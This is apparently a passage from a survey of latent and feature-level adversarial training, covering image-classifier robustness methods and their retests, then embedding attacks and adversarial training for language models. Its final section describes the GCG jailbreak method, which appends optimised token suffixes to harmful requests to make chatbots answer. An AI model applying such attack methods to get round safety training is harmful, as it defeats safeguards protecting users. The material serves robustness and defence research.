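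Latent robustness implies input robustness if the set of latent states that the attack may use contains every state that an allowed input can produce. If $g$ is correct on that whole set, it is correct for every allowed input. The box of 0.1, 0.2 and 0.1 meets this condition. A budget based on an average may not meet it, because some images move the activations more than average. PGD also checks only some of the states in the box, so even a large enough box does not give a guarantee in practice.

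Conversely, the box may require too much robustness. In the example above, training could meet the requirement by using only the third feature. The output would still be $x_2$, and the latent attack could change it by only 0.1. But suppose another network must classify inputs by the sign of $x_2$ using the features $h = (x_1 + x_2,\; x_1)$. An input budget of 0.1 moves these features by up to 0.2 and 0.1. The input $(0,\,0.25)$ is positive and has the features $(0.25,\,0)$, while the input $(0.2,\,-0.25)$ is negative and has the features $(-0.05,\,0.2)$. The state $(0.1,\,0.1)$ lies in the latent boxes of both, so any classifier built on these features must fail the latent attack on at least one of them. Yet subtracting the second feature from the first classifies both inputs correctly under any actual input perturbation within the budget.

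Training can resolve this conflict by changing the lower layers so that $x_2$ has its own feature. If the lower layers cannot change in this way, the latent attack forces errors that no input attack could cause, and training against it may reduce accuracy without improving robustness to input attacks. Whether latent training helps a real classifier therefore depends on how freely its features can change and how closely the latent box fits the reachable states. Both are hard to know without an experiment.

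### Fine-tuning on input and latent attacks

Kumari and colleagues kept the input attack and added a latent one. Their method fine-tunes a network that has already gone through adversarial training, and each update has these steps:

1. Run PGD on a batch of images and compute the loss $J_{\text{adv}}$ on the attacked images.
2. Compute the clean activations of the same batch at one chosen layer, and set the latent budget with the rule above.
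3. Run PGD on these activations and compute the loss $J_{\text{latent}}$ on the attacked activations.
4. Update the weights to lower $\omega J_{\text{adv}} + (1-\omega) J_{\text{latent}}$.

The best value of $\omega$ on CIFAR-10 was 0.2, so the latent attack had four times the weight of the input attack. Fine-tuning lasted only one to five passes through the training data. One control network was fine-tuned with input attacks alone, and another with random noise in place of the latent attack.

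The results cover five data sets. Restricted ImageNet, from Tsipras and colleagues, merges a subset of ImageNet's classes into nine groups. MNIST consists of handwritten digits. The budget was 0.3 on a pixel scale of 0 to 1 for MNIST and 8/255 for the others. The shorter PGD attack took 40 steps on MNIST, 8 on Restricted ImageNet and 10 on the other three.

| Data set | Fine-tuning | Robust: shorter PGD | Robust: 100-step PGD | Clean |
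|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | Input attack | 47.12% | 46.19% | 87.27% |
| CIFAR-10 | Hidden noise | 46.99% | 46.41% | 87.31% |
| CIFAR-10 | Input and latent attack | 53.84% | 53.04% | 87.80% |
| CIFAR-100 | Input attack | 22.72% | 22.21% | 60.38% |
| CIFAR-100 | Hidden noise | 22.44% | 21.86% | 60.27% |
| CIFAR-100 | Input and latent attack | 27.03% | 26.41% | 60.94% |
| SVHN | Input attack | 54.58% | 53.52% | 91.88% |
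| SVHN | Hidden noise | 54.69% | 53.96% | 92.45% |
| SVHN | Input and latent attack | 60.23% | 59.97% | 91.65% |
| Restricted ImageNet | Input attack | 17.52% | 16.04% | 91.83% |
| Restricted ImageNet | Hidden noise | 18.81% | 17.32% | 91.59% |
| Restricted ImageNet | Input and latent attack | 22.00% | 20.11% | 89.86% |
| MNIST | Input attack | 93.75% | 92.92% | 98.40% |
| MNIST | Hidden noise | 93.59% | 92.16% | 98.28% |
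| MNIST | Input and latent attack | 94.21% | 93.31% | 98.38% |

On CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, robust accuracy rose by 6.7 and 4.3 points, and clean accuracy rose by about half a point. Random noise made almost no difference, so the benefit came from the direction of the perturbations rather than from simply disturbing the layer. On Restricted ImageNet, robust accuracy rose by 4.5 points but clean accuracy fell by two, so the method exchanged clean accuracy for robustness without clearly improving the trade-off. Clean accuracy also fell slightly on SVHN, and on MNIST there was almost no room for improvement.

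The paper claims an 8% improvement in robust accuracy on SVHN, but its table shows gains of 5.65 points against the shorter attack and 6.45 against the longer one.

The table also gives results for only the best layer for each data set, which was layer 11 for CIFAR-10, layer 10 for SVHN, layer 7 for CIFAR-100 and Restricted ImageNet, and layer 2 for MNIST. Picking a layer by its results can exaggerate a gain, but this does not seem to explain much of the improvement on CIFAR-10. When Kumari and colleagues switched at random between four layers during training, the network still reached 53.5% robust and 87.3% clean accuracy. The quality of the latent attack mattered more than the choice of layer, as robust accuracy was only 48.8% when a single gradient-sign step replaced PGD at the hidden layer.

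All the robust accuracies in the table come from PGD. Croce and Hein retested the CIFAR-10 network with latent adversarial training, but not the networks for the other data sets. Under their AutoAttack, its robust accuracy fell to 49.12%. This was still 5.1 points above Mądry and colleagues' network, and its clean accuracy was slightly higher, so most of the gain was real.

In the same retest, however, a network from the makers of the *Robustness* software library, trained only on attacked inputs, had 87.0% clean and 49.3% robust accuracy, almost the same as the network with latent training. Another network, trained with input attacks and stopped early to avoid overfitting, reached 53.4% robust accuracy but had lower clean accuracy, at 85.3%. The networks differ in architecture, so this is not a controlled comparison, but it suggests that better input-space training could achieve much of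 what latent fine-tuning added to an older baseline. Casper and colleagues later compared latent and input attacks on another image classifier, a ResNet-50.

### Latent perturbations in single-step training

Training on a single gradient-sign step is much faster than PGD training, but it can cause *catastrophic overfitting*, in which a network suddenly loses its robustness to PGD, often within one pass through the training data. A single step finds a good attack only if the loss rises roughly linearly across the allowed perturbation range. The network can learn a sharply curved loss that is low at the end of the step but high at smaller perturbations. Training then appears to go well, but PGD easily finds the perturbations that the single step misses.

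Park and Lee (2021), in *Reliably fast adversarial training via latent adversarial perturbation*, try to prevent this by adding latent perturbations. One forward and backward pass on clean images gives the gradient at the input and at every hidden layer. At the input and at two hidden layers, their method adds the perturbation

$$\delta_k = \eta_k \,\mathrm{sign}\big(\nabla_{h_k} L\big),$$

where $\eta_k$ is the step size at layer $k$. A second forward pass includes all three perturbations, and the weights change to lower the resulting loss. This takes about as long as ordinary single-step training, because the hidden gradients are a by-product of computing the input gradient.

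Park and Lee derive what the hidden perturbations do to the loss. For small perturbations, the loss changes by approximately the gradient times the perturbation at each layer. A gradient multiplied by its own sign gives the sum of the absolute values of its entries, which is its $\ell_1$ norm. The perturbed loss is therefore

$$L_{\text{perturbed}} \;\approx\; L + \sum_k \eta_k \,\big\|\nabla_{h_k} L\big\|_1 .$$

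If the gradient at a layer is $(3,\,-1,\,0.5)$ and the step size is 0.1, perturbing that layer adds $0.1 \times 4.5 = 0.45$ to the loss. Training on perturbed activations therefore works like a penalty on large gradients at the chosen layers.

Park and Lee connect this penalty with catastrophic overfitting by arguing that smaller gradients also mean less curvature, which makes a single attack step more accurate. They approximate the matrix of second derivatives with a product of the gradient with itself. This is rough, since a function can be strongly curved where its gradient is zero, as the cosine is at its peak. Their measurements still support the conclusion, since the trained network had smaller gradients at the perturbed layers and its loss was nearly linear in the direction of the attack.

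Park and Lee compared the method with other kinds of adversarial training on CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and Tiny ImageNet, a smaller version of ImageNet. All networks had the same architecture, and the perturbation budget was 8/255. "Gradient alignment" is a penalty that keeps the gradients at neighbouring points similar. They measured the robust accuracy in the table by running AutoAttack themselves.

| Training | CIFAR-10: clean / robust | CIFAR-10: minutes | CIFAR-100: clean / robust | Tiny ImageNet: clean / robust |
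|---|---|---|---|---|
| Seven-step PGD | 84.86% / 48.65% | 383 | 59.59% / 26.00% | 48.92% / 18.78% |
| Single step with gradient alignment | 82.88% / 46.22% | 298 | 58.63% / 24.07% | 48.73% / 18.34% |
| Single step | 87.42% / 0.00% | 101 | 61.96% / 0.00% | 36.47% / 6.63% |
| Single step with latent perturbations | 85.91% / 44.62% | 105 | 59.56% / 23.02% | 48.77% / 16.38% |

On CIFAR-10, the latent perturbations prevented the collapse, and training took little more than a quarter as long as PGD training. Clean accuracy was one point higher than with PGD training, and robust accuracy was four points lower. On the other two data sets, clean accuracy was about the same and robust accuracy was two to three points lower.

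Single-step training does not always collapse. A common variant starts the step from a random point within the budget. This variant had only 0.4% robust accuracy in Park and Lee's CIFAR-10 tests, but the network its inventors published reached 43.2% in Croce and Hein's retest, with 83.3% clean accuracy. The difference suggests that the outcome depends heavily on the training settings. The latent perturbations may help mainly by making a collapse less likely.

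Robustness depended on which layers were perturbed, although every version also perturbed the input. With perturbations in the first two of the four groups of layers, the CIFAR-10 network had 44.6% robust accuracy. With perturbations in the last two groups, it had 84.6% clean accuracy but no robustness. With all four groups, clean accuracy fell to 81.4% and robust accuracy was 43.6%. One possible explanation, based on the Lipschitz bound, is that perturbing only deep layers makes the upper part of the network less sensitive but does not limit the lower part, which can still amplify a small change in the pixels. Kumari and colleagues found that a deep layer worked best on CIFAR-10, but they attacked the inputs with full PGD during the same training.

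### Hidden features as a guide for attacks

Hidden layers can also help an attacker who can change only the pixels. Kumari and colleagues built such an attack from their latent one. It alternates between finding a harmful change to the activations and searching for an image within the budget whose activations are close to the changed ones. On CIFAR-10, the network's accuracy was 47.46% under this attack and 47.41% under ten-step PGD. On MNIST, the new attack was somewhat stronger, reducing accuracy to 90.78%, compared with 92.52% for PGD. If images within the budget could produce most of the harmful activations, one would expect a larger advantage over PGD. The small difference fits the worked example above, where no input produces the most damaging activations.

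*LAFEAT* (Yu, Gao and Xu, 2021) uses hidden features to guide an attack on the input pixels. It leaves the defended network unchanged and trains a small extra classifier on the output of each of the network's blocks. PGD then changes the pixels to raise a weighted mix of two losses, the network's own and that of one extra classifier. The attack tries several weights and concentrates on the network's own loss once the extra classifier misclassifies the image. It counts as a success only if the original network misclassifies the image too.

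Using hidden features in an attack can help overcome gradient masking, because these features may still change in ways that an extra classifier can detect when the network's own loss is nearly flat. A stylised-image defence had a published robust accuracy of 78.7% on CIFAR-10, which AutoAttack lowered to 13.4% and LAFEAT to 11.2%. For a defence called manifold regularization, AutoAttack and LAFEAT lowered the published 77.7% to 1.4% and 0.2%, respectively.

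LAFEAT found more adversarial examples than AutoAttack on all 20 CIFAR-10 defences that Yu and colleagues tested, and its maximum computation per image was lower. For the twelve most robust networks, however, the difference was never more than 0.16 points. The accuracy of TRADES, for example, was 53.08% under AutoAttack and 52.98% under LAFEAT. Good input-space adversarial training thus left little for an attack through hidden features to exploit. Kumari and colleagues had found the hidden layers of such networks fragile under direct perturbation, but such fragility is weak evidence that someone can fool a network by altering an image.

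Yu and colleagues also used extra classifiers for defence. They trained two wide networks with seven-step PGD on inputs, and in one of them they also trained classifiers on the hidden blocks to classify the attacked images. Clean accuracy rose from 79.6% to 83.5% with the extra classifiers. Robust accuracy hardly changed, at 47.1% and 47.2% against 100-step PGD and 41.1% and 41.3% against LAFEAT. The extra classifiers may have compensated for a poorly trained baseline, since the network without them was well below the 87.3% clean accuracy that Mądry and colleagues had reached with a wide network and the same kind of training.

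## Penalising unstable features in image classifiers

Adversarial training can also target hidden features while still perturbing only the pixels. Some methods penalise changes in the features or in the class scores computed from them. Others choose the attack by its effect on the features, or add a module that filters the features. Several groups reported much greater robustness than standard adversarial training gives, and higher clean accuracy. Some of these gains disappeared when other researchers ran stronger attacks.

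### Adversarial logit pairing

A classifier's logits are the scores it gives to the classes before it converts them into probabilities. Kannan, Kurakin and Goodfellow (2018), in *Adversarial Logit Pairing*, argue that adversarial training leaves out useful information. It teaches a network that an attacked photograph of a cat still shows a cat, but not that the attacked photograph belongs with one particular original. Their method penalises the distance between the logits of the two:

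$$J + \frac{\lambda}{m}\sum_{i=1}^{m}\big\|z(x_i) - z(x_i')\big\|^2 .$$

Here $J$ is the usual loss on $m$ clean images and their attacked copies, $z$ stands for the logits, and $\lambda$ sets the weight of the penalty.

Suppose that a two-class network gives a clean image the logits $(5,\,1)$ and the attacked copy $(3,\,2)$. Both answers are correct, and the classification loss on the attacked copy is only 0.31. But the squared distance between the two pairs of logits is $4 + 1 = 5$, so with $\lambda = 0.5$ the penalty adds 2.5 to the loss. The network can lower the penalty by making its logits more stable or by making them all smaller. If it divides every logit by ten, the penalty falls to 0.025 and no decision changes. The classification loss counteracts this shrinking because it is higher when correct answers are less confident.

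TRADES has a penalty similar to logit pairing's, but it searches for the perturbation that changes the output most. Logit pairing reuses the perturbation from an attack on the classification, so another perturbation within the budget might change the logits more.

Kannan and colleagues tested the method on ImageNet with a budget of 16/255. Adversarial training on a mixture of clean and attacked images gave 3.9% robust accuracy, and adding the penalty raised this to 27.9%. Clean accuracy was 72% with the penalty, which they described as a slight dip. The gain was much smaller on SVHN, where robust accuracy rose from 44.4% to 46.9% and clean accuracy fell from 96.9% to 96.2%.

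A few months later, Engstrom, Ilyas and Athalye (2018), in *Evaluating and Understanding the Robustness of Adversarial Logit Pairing*, attacked the ImageNet network that Kannan and colleagues had released. The attack reduced its accuracy to 0.6% and produced the targeted wrong class on 98.6% of the images. The main difference was the number of attack steps. Kannan and colleagues had used at most ten on ImageNet, while Engstrom and colleagues ran PGD for up to 1,000 steps or until it converged. Even with the original evaluation code, raising the number of steps from 20 to 100 lowered accuracy considerably. The penalty had sometimes made the loss around an image bumpier, so PGD needed more steps to find the adversarial examples that still existed.

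The first evaluation also used only targeted attacks on ImageNet. Kannan and colleagues chose these because an untargeted attack may succeed merely by making the network confuse two very similar dog breeds. But a network that resists attacks towards a randomly chosen class may still fail when the attacker accepts any error, and the released network's accuracy under an untargeted attack was 0.1%. Engstrom and colleagues also object to targeted attacks during training, because the inner search then lowers the loss for a chosen wrong class instead of raising the loss for the right one.

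Their result does not directly refute the 27.9% figure. Kannan and colleagues accepted the result but replied that their published figures came from other, unreleased networks. The released network had also been trained to classify only clean images and used attacked images only in the penalty, whereas Kannan and colleagues mainly recommended combining the penalty with adversarial training.

Mosbach, Andriushchenko and colleagues tested that combination in *Logit Pairing Methods Can Fool Gradient-Based Attacks* (2018). Their strongest attack on CIFAR-10 and Tiny ImageNet used 400 PGD steps from each of 100 random starting points, with a budget of 16/255. The attacks were untargeted on CIFAR-10 and targeted on Tiny ImageNet.

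| Images in the classification loss | Logit penalty | CIFAR-10: clean / robust | Tiny ImageNet: clean / robust |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean only | No | 83.0% / 0.0% | 53.0% / 0.4% |
| Clean only | Yes | 71.5% / 10.7% | 53.5% / 0.8% |
| Half attacked | No | 73.8% / 7.3% | 46.3% / 9.4% |
| Half attacked | Yes | 70.4% / 10.5% | 45.2% / 13.5% |
| All attacked | No | 65.7% / 6.7% | 41.2% / 16.3% |
| All attacked | Yes | 65.7% / 6.4% | 37.0% / 16.5% |

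On Tiny ImageNet, adding the penalty to full adversarial training raised robust accuracy by 0.2 points, or two of the 1,000 images Mosbach and colleagues tested, and lowered clean accuracy by 4.2 points. With half the images attacked, the penalty raised robust accuracy by 4.1 points and lowered clean accuracy by only 1.1, but full adversarial training without the penalty was even more robust. Logit pairing did better on CIFAR-10, where the network trained with a penalty and a classification loss on clean images beat full adversarial training by 5.8 points of clean accuracy and 4.0 points of robust accuracy. All the robust accuracies are low because the attack budget is twice the usual one for CIFAR-10. Mosbach and colleagues were unsure whether the gain reflected real robustness or a distorted loss that even their attack could not fully overcome.

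Kannan and colleagues proposed two methods that take less computation and involve no attack. Clean logit pairing penalises the distance between the logits of two random training images, and logit squeezing penalises large logits. Mosbach and colleagues trained networks with each method on handwritten digits and first attacked them with the usual PGD settings. Robust accuracy was 62.4% with clean logit pairing and 70.6% with logit squeezing. When they attacked with more and larger steps and 10,000 random starts, robust accuracy fell to 4.1% and 5.0%, respectively. For some images, only a few of the 10,000 starts led to an adversarial example.

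### Feature scattering

An attack that raises the classification loss uses the correct label, so the perturbation can contain a clue to that label. A network may then learn to read the label from the perturbation instead of from the picture, a problem that researchers call label leaking. Zhang and Wang (2019), in *Defense Against Adversarial Attacks Using Feature Scattering-based Adversarial Training*, avoid it by generating the attack without labels. Each update has these steps:

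1. Take a batch of images and start a copy of each at a random point within the perturbation budget.
2. Compute the features of all the originals and all the copies, using the network's output just before it converts scores into probabilities.
3. Change the pixels of all the copies by one step in the direction that increases the distance between the two sets of features, and project them back into the budget.
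4. Train the network to classify the copies correctly.

The distance in the third step comes from optimal transport, which measures how cheaply one can turn one set of points into another:

$$D = \min_{T}\sum_{i,j} T_{ij}\, c(x_i, x_j') .$$

The cost $c$ is one minus the cosine of the angle between two feature vectors, and $T_{ij}$ is the share of original $i$ matched with copy $j$. Minimising over $T$ gives the matching with the lowest total cost, which need not pair an image with its own copy.

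For example, suppose two images A and B each have half the total weight, and the attack moves A's copy close to B in feature space and B's copy close to A. Each image then differs from its own copy by 0.6 but from the other's copy by 0.1. The matching with the smallest average difference pairs A with B's copy and B with A's copy, so the distance between originals and copies is only 0.1. Swapping the images therefore adds little to the distance. To increase it, the attack has to move the copies away from the originals as a group.

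Zhang and Wang compared their method with standard adversarial training on networks of the same architecture. The perturbation budget was 8/255, and the figures below are for 100-step PGD. The "margin loss" is the highest score among the wrong classes minus the score of the right class.

| Data set | Training | Clean | Robust: usual loss | Robust: margin loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | Standard adversarial | 85.7% | 44.8% | 45.4% |
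| CIFAR-10 | Feature scattering | 90.0% | 68.6% | 60.6% |
| CIFAR-100 | Standard adversarial | 59.9% | 22.3% | 23.0% |
| CIFAR-100 | Feature scattering | 73.9% | 46.2% | 30.6% |
| SVHN | Standard adversarial | 93.9% | 46.0% | 47.3% |
| SVHN | Feature scattering | 96.2% | 52.0% | 50.8% |

The reported gains on CIFAR-10 are 15 points in robust accuracy and four in clean accuracy, but the same table gives reason for doubt. Changing the attack's loss lowered the feature-scattering network's robust accuracy by eight points on CIFAR-10 and almost 16 on CIFAR-100, while making almost no difference to the standard networks. On SVHN, the method's robust accuracy also fell from 62.9% to 52.0% when the attack on the usual loss ran for 100 steps instead of 20.

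Croce and Hein later measured the CIFAR-10 network's accuracy under AutoAttack at 36.64%, more than seven points below that of Mądry and colleagues' network. Croce and Hein's improved PGD with the usual loss left accuracy at 64.42%, so a stronger search on that loss would not have exposed the weakness. The most effective single attack used Croce and Hein's own loss and targeted each of the nine wrong classes in turn, which reduced accuracy to 37.29%. The untargeted version reduced it only to 48.96%. The gradient-free Square Attack reduced accuracy to 59.12%, further than the gradient attack on the usual loss, which is a sign of gradient masking.

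Zhang and Wang had looked for such a problem by attacking their network with adversarial images made for other networks. Its accuracy stayed at 79.8% or above, which they took as evidence against a false solution. But images made for another network are usually a weak attack, so this test could not show how accurate the network would be under a strong direct attack.

They also replaced the feature-based perturbations with label-guided ones, leaving the other settings unchanged. This lowered clean accuracy from 90.0% to 86.9% and robust accuracy against the margin loss from 60.6% to 50.3%. The drop in clean accuracy is solid evidence that feature scattering has an effect, but the drop in robust accuracy is not, because the margin-loss attack overestimated the robustness of the feature-scattering network by about 24 points. Feature scattering had traded robustness for clean accuracy, and weak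 attacks made it appear to improve both.

### Feature denoising

Each channel in a convolutional network's hidden layers produces a feature map, which shows how strongly a learned pattern appears at each position in the image. In *Feature Denoising for Improving Adversarial Robustness*, Xie, Wu and colleagues (2018) compared the feature maps of clean images with those of adversarially altered copies. Activity in the clean images' maps was mostly concentrated on the object, while the altered copies' maps also had noise-like activity in irrelevant parts of the image, although the pixels had hardly changed.

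They therefore inserted filtering blocks between hidden layers. The filter that worked best, non-local means, replaces the features $x_i$ at each position with a weighted average over all positions:

$$y_i = \frac{1}{C(x)}\sum_{j} w(x_i, x_j)\, x_j .$$

The weight $w$ depends on the features at the two positions, and $C$ normalises the weights. For instance, with equal weights and activations of 2, 2, 2 and 6, the filter would output 3 everywhere. This would remove a false spike, but also a real one. So the block passes the filtered features through a small trainable layer and adds the result to the unfiltered features. Without this layer, robust accuracy under 100-step PGD fell from 45.5% to 36.8%, and without the addition the network did not train.

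Xie and colleagues' main result was 55.7% robust accuracy on ImageNet under ten-step PGD with a budget of 16/255, compared with the 27.9% that Kannan and colleagues had claimed. The denoising blocks added only 3.2 points, since the same ResNet-152 reached 52.5% without them. Xie and colleagues trained this network only on attacked images, with 30 PGD steps per update on 128 graphics processors. Even their smaller ResNet-101 reached 49.7%, while adversarial training in Kannan and colleagues' experiments had given 3.9%. The architectures differ, but such a large gap suggests that the older baseline had been poorly trained.

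The 3.2-point gain looks more reliable than the gains from logit pairing. The blocks are differentiable, so PGD can attack straight through them, and after 2,000 steps the improvement was still 3.4 points, from 39.2% to 42.6%. Extra capacity does not explain the gain, because Xie and colleagues also trained a network whose blocks had the same trainable layer but no filter, and every kind of filter outperformed it under attacks with full knowledge of the network.

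Clean accuracy also improved, from 62.32% to 65.30%. The blocks made almost no difference when the same two networks were trained only on clean images, where accuracy was 78.91% without them and 79.08% with them. They therefore seem to reduce a loss of accuracy specific to adversarial training, although clean accuracy remained almost 14 points below that of the ordinary network.

A submission with denoising blocks won a 2018 competition in which each defence faced 48 attacks made without knowledge of the network. It had 50.6% accuracy, and the runner-up had 40.8%. This result does not isolate the effect of the blocks, because the winning entry also had a different architecture. In a similar but smaller test by Xie and colleagues, with five attacks from an earlier competition, the ResNet-152 had 43.1% accuracy without blocks, 44.1% with unfiltered blocks and 46.4% with non-local filters. Filters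 that average only neighbouring positions gave 43.6% to 44.4%, which is not a clear improvement on the unfiltered blocks.

All the white-box attacks targeted random classes, so the robust accuracies are probably higher than they would be under untargeted attacks. This affects the network both with and without the blocks, but it leaves some doubt about the size of the gain.

### Suppressing channels

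*Improving Adversarial Robustness via Channel-wise Activation Suppressing* (Bai, Zeng and colleagues, 2021) examines how activity is spread across channels, whereas Xie and colleagues filtered it across positions. Bai and colleagues found that attacked images activate channels more strongly and more uniformly than clean images do. Adversarial training corrects the strength but leaves the activation too uniform. For example, a photograph of a cat might normally activate three channels out of ten, while its attacked copy also activates the other seven. Each of those seven activations may be weak, but together they can add up to a high score for another class.

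Their method suppresses redundant channels during adversarial training, and they report that adding it to existing defences further improves robustness. *CIFS*, a related method, selects channels by their importance to the prediction. It is based on the observation that adversarial training brings the channel activations of attacked images closer to those of clean ones, but leaves channels that count against the correct prediction too active.

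These observations describe the effects of attacks on networks that were not trained to hide those effects. Once a network suppresses certain channels, an attacker can look for perturbations that work through the others or make the network suppress the wrong ones. A convincing test would have to attack the suppression itself. Neither method appears on RobustBench's CIFAR-10 leaderboard for the usual budget of 8/255, so there is no independent figure from that leaderboard for either.

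### Perturbations guided by a latent boundary

*LADDER* (2022), short for latent boundary-guided adversarial training, is designed to achieve a better balance between clean and robust accuracy. It is based on the idea that training examples near the boundary between classes help a network generalise to clean images as well as resist attacks. The method fits a linear support vector machine, a classifier that separates two groups with a flat boundary, to the network's latent features. An attention mechanism weights the features. The method then shifts the features at right angles to the boundary and uses the shifted features to generate adversarial examples for training.

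The shortest way to reach a flat boundary is to move along its normal. Suppose the boundary is $3z_1 + 4z_2 - 5 = 0$ and an image has the latent features $(3,\,1)$. The left side is then 8, and dividing by the length of the vector $(3,\,4)$ gives a distance of 1.6. A shift of 1.6 against the normal takes the features to $(2.04,\,-0.28)$, which is on the boundary. Smaller shifts give examples on the original side, and larger shifts give examples on the other side.

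The same approach appeared earlier in *Latent Adversarial Defence with Boundary-guided Generation* (2019), whose main aim was defence against unknown types of attack. In both versions, a separate linear classifier sets the direction of the latent shift, whereas PGD follows the gradient of the network's own loss. The resulting examples may therefore be more varied than those of PGD, but they are worst cases only to the extent that the linear boundary matches the network's real one. A latent shift of fixed length can change the pixels by varying amounts, so this training does not correspond to a particular input budget. *LADDER* reports an effective trade-off between clean accuracy and robustness, but like the channel methods it has no entry on RobustBench's CIFAR-10 list.

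### MeanSparse under an adaptive attack

MeanSparse, the 2024 method that replaces features near their average with the average itself, had the highest AutoAttack scores in Bunzel's comparison. *RobustBench* (2020) explains that its leaderboard supplements AutoAttack with external adaptive evaluations. For MeanSparse, these evaluations change the result.

The operator has a flat part where the gradient is zero, so the adaptive attack uses the operator normally to compute the network's answer but substitutes a function with a useful gradient to calculate how to change the pixels. The table compares three networks before and after MeanSparse was added, using figures from RobustBench's CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 lists.

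| Original network | Original: clean / AutoAttack | MeanSparse: clean / AutoAttack | MeanSparse: adaptive attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, WideResNet-94-16 | 93.68% / 73.71% | 93.60% / 75.28% | 73.10% |
| CIFAR-10, RaWideResNet-70-16 | 93.27% / 71.07% | 93.24% / 72.08% | 68.94% |
| CIFAR-100, WideResNet-70-16 | 75.22% / 42.67% | 75.13% / 44.78% | 42.25% |

Under AutoAttack alone, MeanSparse appears to improve robustness by one to two points. Under the adaptive attack, all three MeanSparse networks score lower than the originals do under AutoAttack. The originals were not tested with an attack similarly designed for them, so the small deficits don't prove that MeanSparse does harm, but they leave no evidence of a gain in robustness. RobustBench therefore ranks the unmodified network of Bartoldson and colleagues first for CIFAR-10.

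### Clean accuracy as a warning sign

Some feature-based gains survived retesting. *Metric Learning for Adversarial Robustness* (2019), which trains the distances between features, lost less than three points in Croce and Hein's retest and stayed above the network of Mądry and colleagues, but restricting the hidden features left almost no robustness. The table shows these networks alongside feature scattering, with results for two of the attacks in AutoAttack. All results are for CIFAR-10 with a budget of 8/255.

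| Training | Clean | Published robust | PGD, usual loss | PGD, targeted | AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mądry and colleagues | 87.14% | 47.04% | 44.75% | 44.28% | 44.04% |
| Metric learning | 86.21% | 50.03% | 49.65% | 47.44% | 47.41% |
| Feature scattering | 89.98% | 60.6% | 64.42% | 37.29% | 36.64% |
| Restricted hidden features | 89.16% | 32.32% | 8.16% | 1.13% | 0.28% |

The two networks that collapsed had the highest clean accuracy, and a similar pattern appears in a larger set of results. Croce and Hein retested 25 CIFAR-10 networks with this budget, covering many kinds of defence. Nine had more than 89% clean accuracy, and eight of these scored over 15 points below their published robust accuracy. The ninth lost only three points and had been trained on extra unlabelled images. Of the 16 networks with lower clean accuracy, one lost 11.5 points and the others lost at most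 six.

The trade-off between clean accuracy and robustness is a likely explanation. With the standard 50,000 training images, nobody at the time knew how to combine such high clean accuracy with strong robustness, so a claim to have done both probably reflected a weak attack. The same comparison casts doubt on logit pairing. Kannan and colleagues reported 72% clean accuracy on ImageNet, while Xie and colleagues' ResNet-152, adversarially trained with the same budget, reached 62.3%.

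High clean accuracy is no longer suspicious in a network trained on more data. The leading networks on RobustBench's CIFAR-10 list have over 93% clean accuracy. But every network on the list with more than 89% clean and more than 40% robust accuracy was trained on additional photographs or synthetic images, or built on a network that was.

Low clean accuracy is little evidence against masking, however. The k-Winners-Take-All network had a clean accuracy of 79.28%, and its robust accuracy still fell to 18.50% under AutoAttack. A large disagreement between attacks can reveal masking at any level of clean accuracy. For feature scattering, the two versions of PGD in the table differ by 27 points, compared with half a point for Mądry and colleagues' network and about two for metric learning. Agreement between the two versions does not confirm a network's published robust accuracy, though. Both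 almost completely defeated the network with restricted hidden features, whose published figure came from a weaker attack.

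## Perturbing token embeddings in language models

Tokens cannot change in small steps as pixels can, so an attack on text has to try replacing whole tokens. Greedy Coordinate Gradient (GCG), a widely used automated attack on chatbots, appends a string of tokens to a harmful request and keeps swapping tokens in the suffix to make a harmful answer more likely. With a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens, there are about $10^{90}$ possible suffixes of 20 tokens. GCG uses gradients to suggest promising swaps, but it has to run the model on each candidate to find which one helps.

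This makes adversarial training on text very compute-intensive. R2D2 (Mazeika et al., 2024) trains a chatbot against GCG suffixes and, to save time, runs only five GCG steps per update, with 512 candidates at each step. That still takes 2,570 forward and backward passes for each attacked prompt, according to *Efficient Adversarial Training in LLMs with Continuous Attacks* (Xhonneux, Günnemann et al., 2024). The method in that paper instead takes ten PGD steps on the token embeddings, which needs 20 passes.

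### What an embedding attack can reach

Embeddings are the first latent state of a language model, but they also resemble an input. Each token has its own vector, so the lookup loses no information. A perturbation to the embeddings passes through all the model's layers, as a changed word would, while an attack on a deeper layer skips the layers below it.

For their models with 7 billion weights, Xhonneux and colleagues let the attack move each token's embedding by 5% to 7.5% of the average embedding length. Two embeddings of average length at right angles to each other are 141% of that length apart, so the attack is very unlikely to turn one word into another. It also can't add words, whereas GCG adds a suffix.

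*FreeLB* (Zhu, Cheng and colleagues, 2019) calls attacks on embeddings strictly stronger than attacks on text, because they can produce vectors that no text produces. That is true only if the perturbation budget is large enough to reach the embeddings of other tokens. With a small budget, each kind of attack can produce vectors that the other cannot, so only experiments can show whether training on perturbed embeddings protects a model against attacks on text.

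### Clean gains in small models

In early work on embedding attacks, Zhu and colleagues tried to improve clean accuracy rather than produce real adversarial text. They fine-tuned BERT and RoBERTa, transformers that are much smaller than today's chatbots and are mostly used to classify text.

Ordinary PGD training computes $K$ perturbations and trains only on the last. But the backward pass that gives the gradient for the embeddings can also give the gradient for the weights at almost no extra cost. FreeLB keeps these weight gradients, averages them over the $K$ steps and then updates the weights once. In effect it minimises

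$$\mathbb{E}\Big[\frac{1}{K}\sum_{t=0}^{K-1} L\big(f_\theta(X+\delta_t),\,y\big)\Big],$$

where $X$ stands for the embeddings of a text and $\delta_0, \delta_1, \dots$ are the successive perturbations. With three steps, a batch of 32 sentences works like a batch of 96.

On GLUE, a benchmark of nine language-understanding tasks, FreeLB raised the overall score from 78.3 to 79.4 for the smaller BERT model and from 88.5 to 88.8 for the larger RoBERTa model. SMART, a 2020 method by Jiang and colleagues, used embedding attacks to make a model's output less sensitive to small changes in the embeddings. Xhonneux and colleagues report that it also improved generalisation.

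In vision, by contrast, Zhu and colleagues cite clean-accuracy losses of up to 10% on CIFAR-10 and 15% on ImageNet. They argue that a model generalises better if its answer stays the same across a set of perturbations. But that consistency should help image classifiers too, so it doesn't explain why adversarial training raises clean accuracy in language models and lowers it in image classifiers.

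The amount of training data is probably part of the answer. On CoLA, a grammar task with 8,500 training sentences, FreeLB raised RoBERTa's score from 67.6 to 71.1. On MNLI, which has 393,000 examples, the score rose only from 90.2 to 90.6. A task with 3,700 examples is an exception, gaining only 0.7. Still, the overall pattern fits Tsipras and colleagues' results on handwritten digits, where the benefit also shrank with more data.

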